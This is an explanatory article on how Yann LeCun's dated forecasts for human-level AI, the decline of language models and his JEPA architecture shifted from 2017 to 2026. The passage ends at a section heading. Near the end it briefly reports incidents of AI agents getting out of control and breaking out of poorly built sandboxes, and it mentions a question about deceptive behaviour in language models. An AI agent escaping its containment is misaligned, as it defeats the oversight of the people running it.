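# Yann LeCun's forecasts for human-level AI and how they shifted

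## Who is Yann LeCun, and what exactly do the forecasts date?

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which nearly all current AI uses. He worked at Facebook, later Meta, from 2013 to 2025, first as head of its AI research laboratory and then as chief AI scientist. He now chairs a start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, and teaches at New York University. He is a prominent critic of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. LeCun thinks LLMs are useful but won't reach human-level intelligence by being made bigger, and that machines of another design will eventually reach it. Over the years he has put dates on several parts of that view.

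He tends to state it bluntly. In April 2026 he told a full hall that "AI sucks" because systems that can manipulate language fool people into thinking they are smart, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Remarks like that spread widely, often without the qualifications around them.

### Bell Labs, the Turing Award and Facebook

LeCun earned his doctorate in Paris in 1987, spent a year as a postdoc in Toronto with the neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and in 1988 joined AT&T Bell Labs in New Jersey, where he developed the convolutional neural network. This network applies the same small learned filters to every part of an image, so it can detect a pen stroke wherever the stroke appears. Later layers combine strokes into shapes and shapes into objects. Cash machines soon used the design to read the numbers on cheques,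 and by 2018, Quartz noted, it was the standard method for recognising images and video. LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning.

LeCun's forecasts carry weight less because of the prize than because he backed an unfashionable architecture for decades and turned out to be right. He worked on convolutional networks in the late 1980s, but they became popular in image recognition only around 2013. He recounts this history in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika for the journal Daedalus. He says that about fifteen years ago he, Hinton and Bengio were still trying to revive interest in neural networks. Then, within eighteen months of the first papers showing that deep learning improved speech recognition, practically every speech system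 on a mobile phone used it.

The same conversation shows that LeCun misjudged where self-supervised learning would succeed. He had long advocated this method, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its own data without human labels. He expected it to succeed in video, where he had worked on prediction for at least ten years, but it succeeded in text, where it led to LLMs. He says he was surprised that such a simple form of prediction works so well for text.

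In 2013 Mark Zuckerberg recruited LeCun to found FAIR, Facebook's AI research laboratory. By his own count, LeCun spent five years as its director and seven as the company's chief AI scientist. Accounts of his career often get this wrong. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), for example, gives him twelve years as Meta's chief AI scientist, which is his whole time at the company. Quartz reported in January 2018 that he was stepping down as head of FAIR to become chief AI scientist. Analytics India Magazine's *Why Did Facebook Shake Up Its AI Research Team?* adds that the management of the laboratory had changed hands some months before. That probably explains why the biography on Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun* ends the directorship in 2017 and starts the new title in 2018.

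From 2018, LeCun guided FAIR's research and spoke for the company on scientific matters, but he no longer managed the laboratory. He says he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first one, Llama.

### What a large language model does

An LLM is a neural network that learns from text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Given "the cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, such as a high one for "mat", a lower one for "roof" and one close to zero for "therefore". To write, the system picks a token, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text. Researchers call this autoregressive because each token depends on the ones before it. LeCun points out that the method suits language because the vocabulary is finite, so a network can assign a probability to every candidate. That isn't possible for video, because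 nobody can list every possible next frame.

Training a system only to predict text produces one that continues text. Developers then train it further to answer questions. Experts write good answers for it to imitate, or people rate its outputs and the training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more likely. When the output is a program or a mathematical proof, a computer can run or check it, and the result replaces the human rating.

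Some current systems have one network generate many candidate answers and a second network score them and keep the best. In a discussion with Manyika, LeCun describes these systems as "no longer pure LLMs" and regards the generating and selecting as a very primitive form of search. The distinction is technically fair, but it makes any prediction about the fate of LLMs less precise. If every added part turns an LLM into something else, then LLMs are already disappearing, and nobody who uses the systems would notice. It is more useful to ask whether a system still relies mainly on next-token prediction.

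### AGI, human-level AI and AMI

Most people in the field call the goal artificial general intelligence, or AGI. LeCun told Manyika that what they really mean is human-level AI, or systems with all the capabilities of humans and perhaps better ones in some domains. He accepts that goal but rejects the name AGI because it implies that human intelligence is general, and he thinks it plainly is not. Evolution shaped it for what was useful to one species. A thirty-dollar gadget beats almost anybody at chess, and computers are far better than the people who once made careers out of filling in tables of logarithms.

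LeCun also makes a more theoretical argument, based on the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning. Roughly, no learning method beats the others on average across all conceivable problems, so a method that does well on some must do badly on others. He concludes that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently, and that a completely general intelligence cannot exist. This seems right, but it has very little bearing on when AGI might arrive. The theorems cover all conceivable problems, nearly all of which are patternless noise, and people who predict AGI by some date don't mean a machine that can master those. LeCun seems to agree that the dispute is about wording: "it's the word general that I just don't agree with."

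His own term is advanced machine intelligence, or AMI, which he pronounces like the French word for "friend". It means the kind of intelligence found in animals and humans. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said such a system must learn from its senses how the world works, remember, reason, plan actions toward an objective, and be controllable and safe by design. AMI is a lower bar than "human-level" suggests, because LeCun considers animals really smart and thinks current AI does not come close to them in understanding the physical world or in planning. A machine with the good sense of a cat would qualify as AMI but would not be human-level AI, so we cannot read a date he gives for AMI as his date for human-level AI.

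Human-level AI, by contrast, is a very demanding standard because it covers every domain in which people are good. At a press event in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that today's AI merely reproduces accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). By LeCun's definition, a machine that outdid every living mathematician would still fall short if it could not find its way around an unfamiliar kitchen.

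LeCun still told Manyika there is "no question in my mind" that machines will some day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, science included. But he expects this to happen gradually. In Seoul he said that AI evolves gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman machine will suddenly appear and rule humanity. He calls the idea that ten people working in secret will produce AGI within a few years "complete BS", because the problem still needs several conceptual breakthroughs and no single group has a monopoly on good ideas. If he is right that progress is gradual, human-level AI will have no single moment of arrival. Any date for it marks when machines match humans in the last, hardest domains, and observers could disagree by years about when that happened.

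### Three different dates

LeCun's forecasts answer three questions, and each has its own date:

- When will LLMs stop being the central component of AI systems?
- When will a new architecture emerge that can do what LLMs cannot?
- When will human-level AI arrive?

LeCun expects a new architecture to displace LLMs from the centre of AI and, after more work, lead to human-level AI. But each of these events could happen without the others. A new architecture might greatly improve robots while offices keep using LLMs for another twenty years. LLMs might give way to a cheaper design that is no closer to human-level intelligence. And if LeCun is wrong about the technology, human-level AI might arrive with an LLM still at its core.

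The gaps between the dates could also be long. LeCun told Manyika that a research idea can take five, ten, twenty or even thirty years to change an industry, and that deep learning did take that long. The meaning of "emerge" is also unclear. In June 2025 researchers published V-JEPA 2, a model of the type LeCun favours, which had learned from more than a million hours of video and could guide robot arms to pick up and place objects. V-JEPA 2 shows that the new architecture has already emerged if a working prototype is enough, but it does not meet the test if the architecture has to beat LLMs at something customers pay for.

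Headlines tend to merge these questions. In January 2026 LeCun gave the Financial Times an interview about leaving Meta, and The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarised it. One subheading reads "LeCun thinks LLMs are going nowhere", which sounds like a forecast that the technology is finished. In the quote below it, LeCun says that LLMs "basically are a dead end when it comes to superintelligence". That is a claim about how to reach human-level AI and beyond, not a prediction of how long people will use and pay for LLMs. If LLMs are still a huge business in 2040 but have never matched a person in every domain, LeCun's claim will hold even though the subheading will look wrong. The article also says to expect early "baby" versions of his new systems within a year, but that date applies only to the new architecture, not to human-level AI or the future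 use of LLMs.

### Leaving Meta

The interview came at the end of a bad year for LeCun's side of the company. Meta released its Llama 4 language model in April 2025 with misleading test scores. LeCun told the Financial Times that the team had used different versions of the model for different tests and the results "were fudged a little bit". By his account, Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group. In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and recruited its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to help lead a new superintelligence effort. Wang became chief AI officer and LeCun's boss. Meta also gave the new organisation, Superintelligence Labs, its own chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

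The change reached FAIR too. LeCun had modelled the lab on Bell Labs, hiring the best people, giving them a good direction and leaving them alone. Much of its work had no immediate commercial use. Now, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*, LeCun struggled to get money for fundamental research while billions went to new projects and star hires. Meta also tightened its control over publication, a sore point for LeCun, who holds that unpublished work is not research. In October the company announced it would cut about 600 AI jobs, some of them at FAIR. Its stated reason, according to PYMNTS's *LeCun’s Exit Deals a Blow to Meta’s AI Ambitions Amid Cost Pressures*, was to make the unit more agile.

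LeCun announced on November 19, 2025 that he would leave at the end of the year and start a company. In a post quoted by Capital Brief, he wrote that an independent company was a way to maximise the "broad impact" of AMI research, some of which lay outside Meta's business. He thanked Zuckerberg and other executives and said Meta would be a partner. By January he was more critical. He told the Financial Times that staying had become "politically difficult", that the new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled", and that Wang was young and had no research experience. "You don't tell a researcher what to do," he said of the new reporting line.

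Meta did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (2025), and a spokesperson quoted in Briefly's *Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, is walking away after 12 years* confirmed the departure and the partnership without describing either. The account of the quarrel therefore comes mostly from LeCun, though the reorganisation and the job cuts are public and broadly consistent with it.

### AMI Labs, and who gains from the forecasts

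The new company took its name from LeCun's term. Its chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, who also heads the medical software firm Nabla. LeCun, who called himself "too disorganized" and too old for the daily work, is executive chairman. On March 10, 2026, AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026) announced $1.03 billion from investors including Cathay Innovation, Bezos Expeditions, Nvidia, Samsung and Temasek, with offices in Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that the deal valued the company, then less than three months old, at $3.5 billion before the new money. Oreskovic's *Yann LeCun's raises $1 billion in bet against LLMs* (2026) calls the deal Europe's largest seed round to date and says the company's central bet is that LLMs are the wrong tool.

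LeCun's financial interest used to conflict with his scepticism about LLMs, but now it supports it. Until the end of 2025 he was paid by Meta, which built LLMs and was spending heavily on them. His scepticism was awkward for the company, and he says that plenty of people there wanted him to keep quiet. People who speak against their employer's interest usually deserve some extra credence, though perhaps not much in this case, because LeCun's own research programme at FAIR was the rival approach and competed with LLMs for Meta's money. Since then he has had a financial interest in LLMs falling short, because AMI Labs would lose most of its reason to exist if they reached human-level intelligence without help.

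But LeCun held his opinion of LLMs before he raised the money. In May 2025, while still at Meta, he told the interviewer Alex Kantrowitz that scaling up LLMs would not produce human-level AI: "This is just not going to happen." In March 2026, after raising the billion dollars, he made the same claim to WIRED, calling the idea of extending LLMs that far "complete nonsense", a line that Slashdot's *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion To Build AI* reproduces. His new financial interest is more likely to affect his dates for the new architecture, since a start-up has to promise results before its investors lose patience. AMI Labs appears to have asked its investors for a long wait, as the encyclopedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* describes it as a research organisation that does not expect to have a product to sell for around five years.

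## What dates has LeCun given, and did they move?

Between 2017 and 2024, LeCun's forecast for human-level AI shortened from "decades" to perhaps ten years if his own research works out. It has moved less since then than headlines suggest. His optimistic forecast is the early or middle 2030s, and his pessimistic one is the 2040s or later. His deadline for LLMs was just as far away in June 2026 as it had been in January 2025.

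### Before 2024: decades, and no number

The earliest time span dates from April 2017, when LeCun still ran FAIR. Castellanos reported in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (2017), an article on a speech LeCun gave in New York, that machines matching human intelligence were decades away. "Decades" is the reporter's word. In the fuller quotation on the news site OODA Loop, LeCun gave no date but told the audience not to worry about "some secretive company coming up with a solution in five years". He was right, as no company had done so by April 2022.

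In a 2019 interview he explained why he would not be more precise. He said AI researchers have a range of mountains to climb but can see only the first, and there might be fifty more behind it. The first was getting machines to learn how the world works by watching it, as babies do. He thought earlier researchers had been too optimistic for the same reason. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon named a program the General Problem Solver before it became clear that the time needed to solve interesting problems grows exponentially with their size.

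The mountain metaphor is an argument against giving any number, because nobody can add up the time for obstacles they can't count. It also implies that hidden obstacles can only make a forecast too early, since each one adds time. LeCun has used some version of this argument ever since, including when he did give a number.

In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, LeCun said human-level AI would take "years, if not decades", which allowed for a shorter wait without committing him to one. In a conversation that year, transcribed as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng credited him with having long spoken against AI hype. Late in the year, LeCun responded to a forecast by Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would be "fairly competitive" with people in under five years. According to OODA Loop, he questioned Huang's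 motive: "There is an AI war, and he's supplying the weapons."

### 2024: the decade changes sides

LeCun gave a much fuller answer on March 7, 2024, in the interview published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Asked why human-level AI was not coming soon, he said machines would have to learn from video how the world works, remember a great deal, and reason and plan. These parts would then have to be made to work together. After that would come hierarchical planning, in which a system breaks a large goal into smaller ones, and the ability to reconfigure itself for whatever situation it meets. He said all of this would take "at least a decade and probably much more", because there were problems researchers had not yet run into.

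He also estimated that computers might match the computing power of the human brain in "the next couple of decades". By his reckoning, that would take 100,000 to a million graphics processors, each drawing half a kilowatt to a kilowatt, while the brain runs on about 25 watts. At those figures, one artificial brain would need between 50 megawatts and a gigawatt. That is roughly the range of large AI data centres today, so power demand would not prevent anyone from building a first machine, though it would prevent everybody from having one. LeCun did say that the new hardware was needed to make such systems ubiquitous.

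But in the same interview LeCun, then 63, said he saw "a path towards potentially human-level intelligence" and hoped to succeed "before I need to retire". Accurate quotes from the interview could therefore make him look either optimistic or pessimistic.

Over the following months he gave shorter estimates. In May 2024 he told the Financial Times that it might take ten years. In October he wrote on X that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and said this agreed with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had spoken of several thousand days. The two estimates are consistent if "several thousand" means 2,000 to 3,000 days, which is about five and a half to a little over eight years and would put human-level AI between 2030 and the end of 2032. LeCun added that it could take much longer, as things in AI almost always do.

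The post on X echoed a talk LeCun gave that autumn, in which he said it would take years, "if not a decade", to get everything in his proposed architecture to work. The post applied that timeline to human-level AI, so LeCun himself merged the two, as journalists also do.

In a podcast that November, apparently his interview with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath, he said human-level AI was "quite possibly within a decade", close to the views of Altman and of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. BestHub's *Yann LeCun Discusses AI, Self‑Supervised Learning, and the Future of AGI*, a written summary of that interview, reports that he revised his earlier predictions from decades to five to ten years, though the summariser may have been the one to call it a revision. Still, his forecast had shortened since March, when he thought human-level AI would take at least a decade.

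### Davos, and the forecasts since he left Meta

LeCun made his most quoted forecast, which was about LLMs, at the January 2025 meeting in Davos. According to the transcript of the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, an audience member asked whether anyone had a picture of AI in five years. LeCun said the current paradigm had a shelf life of three to five years, and said of LLMs that within five years "nobody in their right mind would use them anymore". The next sentence is garbled in the transcript, but he was almost certainly adding "at least not as the central component of an AI system".

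With that qualification, LeCun's forecast would still be right if an AI system in 2030 used an LLM to turn its conclusions into sentences, much as a person uses the language areas of the brain. Later in the same session he left the qualification out, answering a question about deceptive behaviour in LLMs by saying that they would not be with us five years from now.

Near the start, LeCun also said without qualification that a new paradigm for AI architectures would emerge within three to five years. Later he said this would happen if the plan at Meta succeeded "with the timetable that we hope". The resulting systems "may have some level of common sense", he said, and the coming decade might then be the decade of robotics. On human-level AI, he said only that it would not arrive within two years.

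In December 2025, as he was leaving Meta, LeCun gave his widest range on the podcast The Information Bottleneck. He said that in the most optimistic case, something close to human intelligence "or maybe dog intelligence" was five to ten years away, but that it could take twenty years or more if researchers hit an unforeseen obstacle. Dog and human intelligence are far apart, and it is unclear which part of the five-to-ten-year range applies to each.

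Two months later, at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, LeCun sounded gloomier. A moderator asked whether we are on a path to creating the smartest mind humanity has ever known, and whether it would happen in our lifetime. "Maybe in the lifetime of some people here, possibly not in mine," LeCun replied, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026). He was 65, and a man that age can expect to live a little under twenty more years, so his answer points to the mid-2040s. The question also set a higher bar than human-level AI, since a machine could match ordinary people in every domain without being the smartest mind ever.

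At Brown University in April, LeCun said that "at the very best" researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level AI, but they would not have reached it. In June 2026 he told Bloomberg that LLMs would be largely obsolete within five years.

He kept making the case against LLMs after that, for instance at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July, as Dina reports. In October, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quoted him on a recent run of incidents in which AI agents had got out of control. He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. He did not argue that dangerous machines are too far off to worry about, so his calm about those incidents does not depend on his dates.

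| Date | Occasion | What LeCun said | Which question | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Speech in New York | No solution "in five years"; "decades" in the reporter's paraphrase | Human-level AI | After 2022, perhaps after 2037 |
| 2023 | Public remarks | "years, if not decades" | Human-level AI | None |
| March 2024 | Lex Fridman Podcast | "at least a decade and probably much more" | Human-level AI | 2034 at the earliest |
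| May 2024 | Financial Times | Perhaps ten years | Human-level AI | About 2034 |
| October 2024 | Post on X | "several years if not a decade" | Human-level AI | Late 2020s to 2034, possibly much later |
| November 2024 | Podcast | "quite possibly within a decade" | Human-level AI | By 2034 |
| January 2025 | Davos | New paradigm within "three to five years" | New architecture | 2028 to January 2030 |
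| January 2025 | Davos | "nobody in their right mind would use them" | Decline of LLMs | By January 2030 |
| January 2025 | Davos | Not "within two years" | Human-level AI | After January 2027 |
| December 2025 | The Information Bottleneck | Five to ten years at best, otherwise twenty or more | Human-level AI, "or maybe dog intelligence" | 2030 to 2035, or after 2045 |
| January 2026 | Financial Times | "Baby" versions within a year | New architecture | By January 2027 |
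| February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit | "possibly not in mine" (his lifetime) | Smartest mind ever, a higher bar than human-level AI | Perhaps the mid-2040s or later |
| April 2026 | Brown University | On a good path at best, "not yet at human intelligence" | Human-level AI | After April 2031 |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg | Largely obsolete within five years | Decline of LLMs | By mid-2031 |

### The deadline that stays five years away

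At Davos, LeCun gave LLMs until January 2030. Seventeen months later, he told Bloomberg they had until the middle of 2031, so his deadline had moved by as much time as had passed. If he had kept to the original date, he would have said they had about three and a half years left.

The two statements are logically compatible, since anything that happens by January 2030 also happens within five years of June 2026. LeCun hasn't withdrawn the earlier deadline, but his later statement allows more time. He may also be using "five years" as a round number for "fairly soon", in which case it would be a mistake to calculate an exact month from it.

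At Davos, LeCun described a plan with a timetable, so his estimate of the time left should shrink as the years pass. He could reasonably keep saying "five years" if the decline of LLMs depended instead on a breakthrough that was equally likely in any year, because the expected wait would stay the same however long he had already waited.

The Davos forecast also left very little time from the start. LeCun expected the new paradigm to emerge between 2028 and January 2030, and LLMs to lose their central place by the end of that period. If the new systems had arrived near the end, the whole industry would have had to switch to them at once, though by his own account such changes take at least five years. The 2031 deadline also leaves too little time, because AMI Labs does not expect to have a product for sale until about then. To meet it, somebody else would have to replace LLMs first, or customers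 would have to drop them remarkably fast.

So the slip probably doesn't mean the research went badly. LeCun cited no failed experiment, and since he had allowed at least three years, the continued use of LLMs in mid-2026 isn't evidence against him. The slip does show that he treats the deadline loosely, which gives readers reason to do the same. It is still fair to score each forecast against its own date, so the Davos forecast comes due in January 2030 even if he says "five years" again in 2029.

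### Did human-level AI get closer or further away?

Read in order, the quotations seem to show LeCun growing more hopeful during 2024 and then less hopeful. His estimate went from at least a decade in March 2024 to quite possibly less than a decade in November. By early 2026, he doubted he would live to see a machine smarter than any human.

Most of this movement disappears when the forecasts are converted to calendar years. In November 2024 LeCun allowed for human-level AI by 2034, and his optimistic range in December 2025 ran to 2035. In April 2026 he ruled out the years before spring 2031, which removes only the first few months of that range, or perhaps nothing if its early end referred to dog-level AI. His pessimistic statements are also stable. "Probably much more" than a decade from 2024, twenty years or more from 2025, and "possibly not" in a 65-year-old's lifetime all fit the mid-2040s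 or later.

This suggests that LeCun has kept to a wide range since 2024 and stresses different parts of it on different occasions. In the longer recording of the India session on Dailymotion, for example, he takes well under a minute to say that we are still very far from human-level AI, correct himself at once ("We're not very far, we're getting close"), say that we can see the end of the tunnel, and rule out superintelligence within two years. Reporting narrows the range further. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) prints "Possibly not in mine" as his answer to whether superintelligence would arrive in the near term. He had been asked about our lifetime, and the article leaves out his remark that some people in the room might see it.

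LeCun's statement in March 2024 that human-level AI would take "at least a decade" doesn't fit a constant range, because that November he said it could quite possibly take less. The most likely explanation is that in November he was assuming his research programme would succeed, while in March he was allowing for obstacles nobody had met yet. The programme is based on the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of what comes next in a video instead of every pixel. He told Fridman that he was more excited about the direction of AI than he had been in ten years, and that until five or six years earlier there had been few good ways to train such systems.

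That growing confidence accounts well for the change between 2017, when he spoke of no particular route, and 2024, when he had one. It can't explain the change within 2024, because he already had the route in March and did not point to any new result in November. Some of that change may just be loose wording, since he said "several years if not a decade" off the cuff.

On balance, LeCun's best case moved a decade or more earlier at some point before 2024 and has stayed in the first half of the 2030s since, with a slightly later start after his talk at Brown. His worst case has hardly moved. He hasn't given a probability for either, so his statements in the table are as consistent with a 5% chance of JEPA working on schedule as with a 60% chance.

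The history LeCun cites supports the lower figure. In India he said that whenever scientists find a new paradigm for AI, people claim that a computer will be the smartest entity on the planet within ten years, and that they have been wrong four or five times in seventy years. His November 2024 forecast fits the same pattern, since he had a new paradigm and said human-level AI would quite possibly arrive within a decade.

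## Why does LeCun think language models cannot get there, and what would?

LeCun bases his dates on two technical claims. The first is that LLMs lack abilities that scaling will not give them, and the second is that systems built on JEPA can acquire those abilities. His main arguments for the first claim are weaker than he makes them sound, though parts of them are valid. Experiments support the second claim, but so far only on short, simple tasks.

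LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that LLMs lack four abilities, or have them only "in a very primitive way": understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning.

He had already sketched an alternative in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. According to the summary *[LeCun] A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022), it addresses three problems. Machines must learn, mostly by watching, to represent the world, predict it and act in it. They must reason and plan in ways that fit the standard training method, which adjusts a network little by little to reduce its errors. They must do all this at several levels of detail and over several time scales. LeCun proposed a set of connected modules, one of which, JEPA, learns how the world behaves. In a ZDNET interview that year, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he compared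 the paper to a proposal for building rockets that gives the basic principles but not the details.

### Has a four-year-old seen more data than an LLM?

LeCun's best-known argument compares the text used to train an LLM with what a small child sees. He estimated in 2024 that a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read that text. A four-year-old has been awake for only about 16,000 hours, but the optic nerve carries a lot of data in that time. LeCun has given two versions of this calculation.

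| | March 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of training text | 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | About 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Optic nerve | 20 megabytes a second | 2 megabytes a second |
| Child's total by age four | About 10¹⁵ bytes | About 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Child's total divided by text | About 50 | About 1 |

Part of that fall comes from a tenfold lower figure for the optic nerve, and the rest comes from larger estimates of the amount of text. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a 2024 blog post that checked his numbers, had already put the nerve's capacity closer to 2 megabytes a second than 20.

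The 2024 version implied that text holds too little data, but the later version can't support that conclusion because its totals for text and video are equal. It does show that video is much easier to come by, since 10¹⁴ bytes is nearly all public text, while 16,000 hours of video is a tiny amount by internet standards. But this is also a problem for LeCun. The video used to train V-JEPA 2 would fill a four-year-old's waking life about sixty times, yet the model has nothing like a four-year-old's understanding, so a shortage of visual data can't be the whole explanation.

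Bytes are a poor measure of information. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, so the information content is probably orders of magnitude lower, according to the blog post. Text is already condensed. When Fridman raised this, LeCun agreed but replied that self-supervised learning needs redundancy, because a system can predict one part of its data from another only if the parts are related. That is a reasonable point about learning, but with it he abandons the original comparison, because more redundant data carries less information per byte. A child born blind also misses nearly all of these bytes and still develops common sense. LeCun could answer with a claim he made to Fridman, that touch has a similar bandwidth to vision.

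LeCun's remaining argument is that most of what babies learn about objects and gravity never appears in text, because nobody needs to say it. This may well be true, but it is an argument against training on text alone, not against predicting tokens, since developers can train one network on text and video together. LeCun expects that combination to win eventually, but for now he calls it cheating because language hides the weaknesses of the system's vision.

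### Do errors pile up?

An LLM writes one token at a time, and LeCun argues that it can go wrong at each one. If every token has the same probability *e* of making the answer unacceptable, an answer of *n* tokens stays acceptable with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. When *e* is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being acceptable, and one of 1,000 tokens has a chance of about 1 in 23,000.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun called "a very strong assumption". In real text, most tokens are nearly certain given what came before, and only a few carry much risk of error. If only five of the 100 tokens carry the 1% risk, the answer is correct 95% of the time.

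The argument also assumes that a model can never correct an error. People make mistakes in long calculations and can still finish correctly because they check their work. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each token and, once off track, a 10% chance at each later token of noticing and correcting itself. Its chance of being on track then levels off at about 91% as the answer gets longer, instead of declining exponentially toward zero.

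When Fridman asked whether a model might return to the truth after an error, LeCun gave a different argument. He said developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of what people will ask, but the remaining questions are too varied to cover, and the model may answer those with nonsense. One example was an English question with a few words replaced by their equivalents in another language. This argument is better because it doesn't depend on the length of the answer. It implies that LLMs will fail on unfamiliar problems, yet LLM-based systems solved many open mathematical problems in 2026. LeCun could reply that those systems are not pure LLMs.

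### What counts as a pure LLM?

LeCun thinks a pure LLM answers without searching. He told Fridman that its reasoning is primitive because the amount of computation depends only on the number of tokens, not on how hard the question is.

That objection has lost most of its force. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and write more of them for harder problems, so they spend more computation on those problems. In 2024 LeCun correctly expected that many systems would learn to plan their answers within a few years. But he also expected their blueprint to be "extremely different" from that of autoregressive LLMs, and reasoning models still produce their steps one token at a time.

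By the distinction LeCun drew with Manyika, a model of that kind is still pure when run once, but not when it searches with the help of a verifier, such as a second network that scores its answers. The distinction is reasonable because a verifier adds a way to find out that an answer is wrong, which prediction lacks. But it also makes the claim that pure LLMs will never reach human-level AI very hard to refute. Any system that got there would almost certainly include a verifier, even if its developers had changed nothing in the language model itself.

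LeCun also makes a riskier claim, that the search should take place among abstract representations, not strings of tokens. In the design he described to Fridman, a network takes a question and a proposed answer and outputs a single number, close to zero if the answer is good and large if it is bad. The system adjusts an abstract "thought" until that number is as low as possible, and then a simple decoder puts the thought into words. If a system that searches over tokens ever matches people in every domain, LeCun will have been wrong about this, whatever the system is called.

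### Why not predict video the way LLMs predict text?

An LLM gives every possible token a probability, but no network can do that for every possible video frame. The number of possible colour pictures just 256 pixels wide and high has more than 470,000 digits. Much of the detail in a video is also unpredictable. If a camera pans across a room, a system might guess that a wall is coming, but not the texture of the carpet. LeCun says the networks FAIR trained to predict pixels never learned good representations.

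Generative video models have since avoided the first difficulty. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from an image a little at a time. Starting from pure noise, it can produce a plausible frame without calculating the probability of every other possible frame. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that combines this method with autoregressive prediction. The model generates up to a minute of video and keeps the scene consistent in three dimensions, and World Labs says it keeps improving with more training computation.

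LeCun can still argue that generating every pixel is wasteful if the aim is to decide what to do. At a machine-learning conference in July 2026, an AMI Labs speaker claimed that JEPA has a "structural" advantage over generative world models, according to 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁*. The best evidence for this comes from *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), in which both kinds of model controlled a robot arm. Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, took four minutes to choose each movement and never succeeded in picking up a cup and putting it in the right place. The V-JEPA 2 model took 16 seconds per movement and succeeded 80% of the time.

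LeCun is a co-author, each figure comes from about ten attempts, and as far as the team knew, nobody had tried to control a robot with Cosmos before. The result therefore supports a claim about how much computation generative models needed for this task in 2025, but it doesn't show that they can't learn how the world works.

### How JEPA works

The abstract summary that JEPA predicts is called a representation. It is the list of numbers into which a network encodes an input, keeping some details and dropping others. For video, training goes like this:

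1. Take a clip and make a copy with some regions masked out.
2. One encoder turns the masked copy into a representation, and a second encoder does the same with the full clip.
3. A predictor tries to work out the full clip's representation from the masked copy's.
4. The error is the distance between the predicted representation and the real one. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

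On a windy day nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move. Training penalizes a pixel predictor for every leaf it gets wrong, while a JEPA encoder can record that the leaves are moving and leave out how each one moves.

But the encoders can reduce the error to zero by outputting the same numbers for every input, which leaves the representation with no information about the world. Researchers call this collapse. LeCun used an early remedy in a 1993 paper, which is to also show the system pairs of different images and push their representations apart. V-JEPA 2 makes the second encoder a slowly updated average of the first and doesn't train it directly. A third method, VICReg, penalises the system when any number in the representation barely varies between inputs, or when two of the numbers carry the same information.

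None of these worked reliably. Ten months after LeCun forecast a new paradigm at Davos, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) called JEPA training "brittle" in *LeJEPA* and compared designing remedies to a game of Whac-A-Mole.

Balestriero and LeCun's own remedy, SIGReg, pushes the representations of many inputs toward a round cloud with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) spread in every direction. Checking the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so SIGReg projects it onto random lines and compares the spread along each line with a bell curve. A collapsed cloud is a single point, so it fails this test on every line. Balestriero and LeCun prove that a round Gaussian cloud is the best shape when the representation's future use is unknown, because a lopsided cloud always does worse on some task. An encoder trained this way reached 79% on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs,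 with only a simple classifier on top.

For planning, the predictor must also take actions into account, so it predicts the next representation from the current one and a possible movement. The system encodes a picture of the goal, tries out many sequences of movements in the predictor, and keeps the ones that end closest to the goal. It then generates new sequences similar to those and repeats the process. After carrying out the first movement or two of the best sequence, it observes the scene again and makes a new plan. Engineers have steered rockets by much the same method since the 1960s, but they had to write the physics by hand.

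### What JEPA systems have done so far

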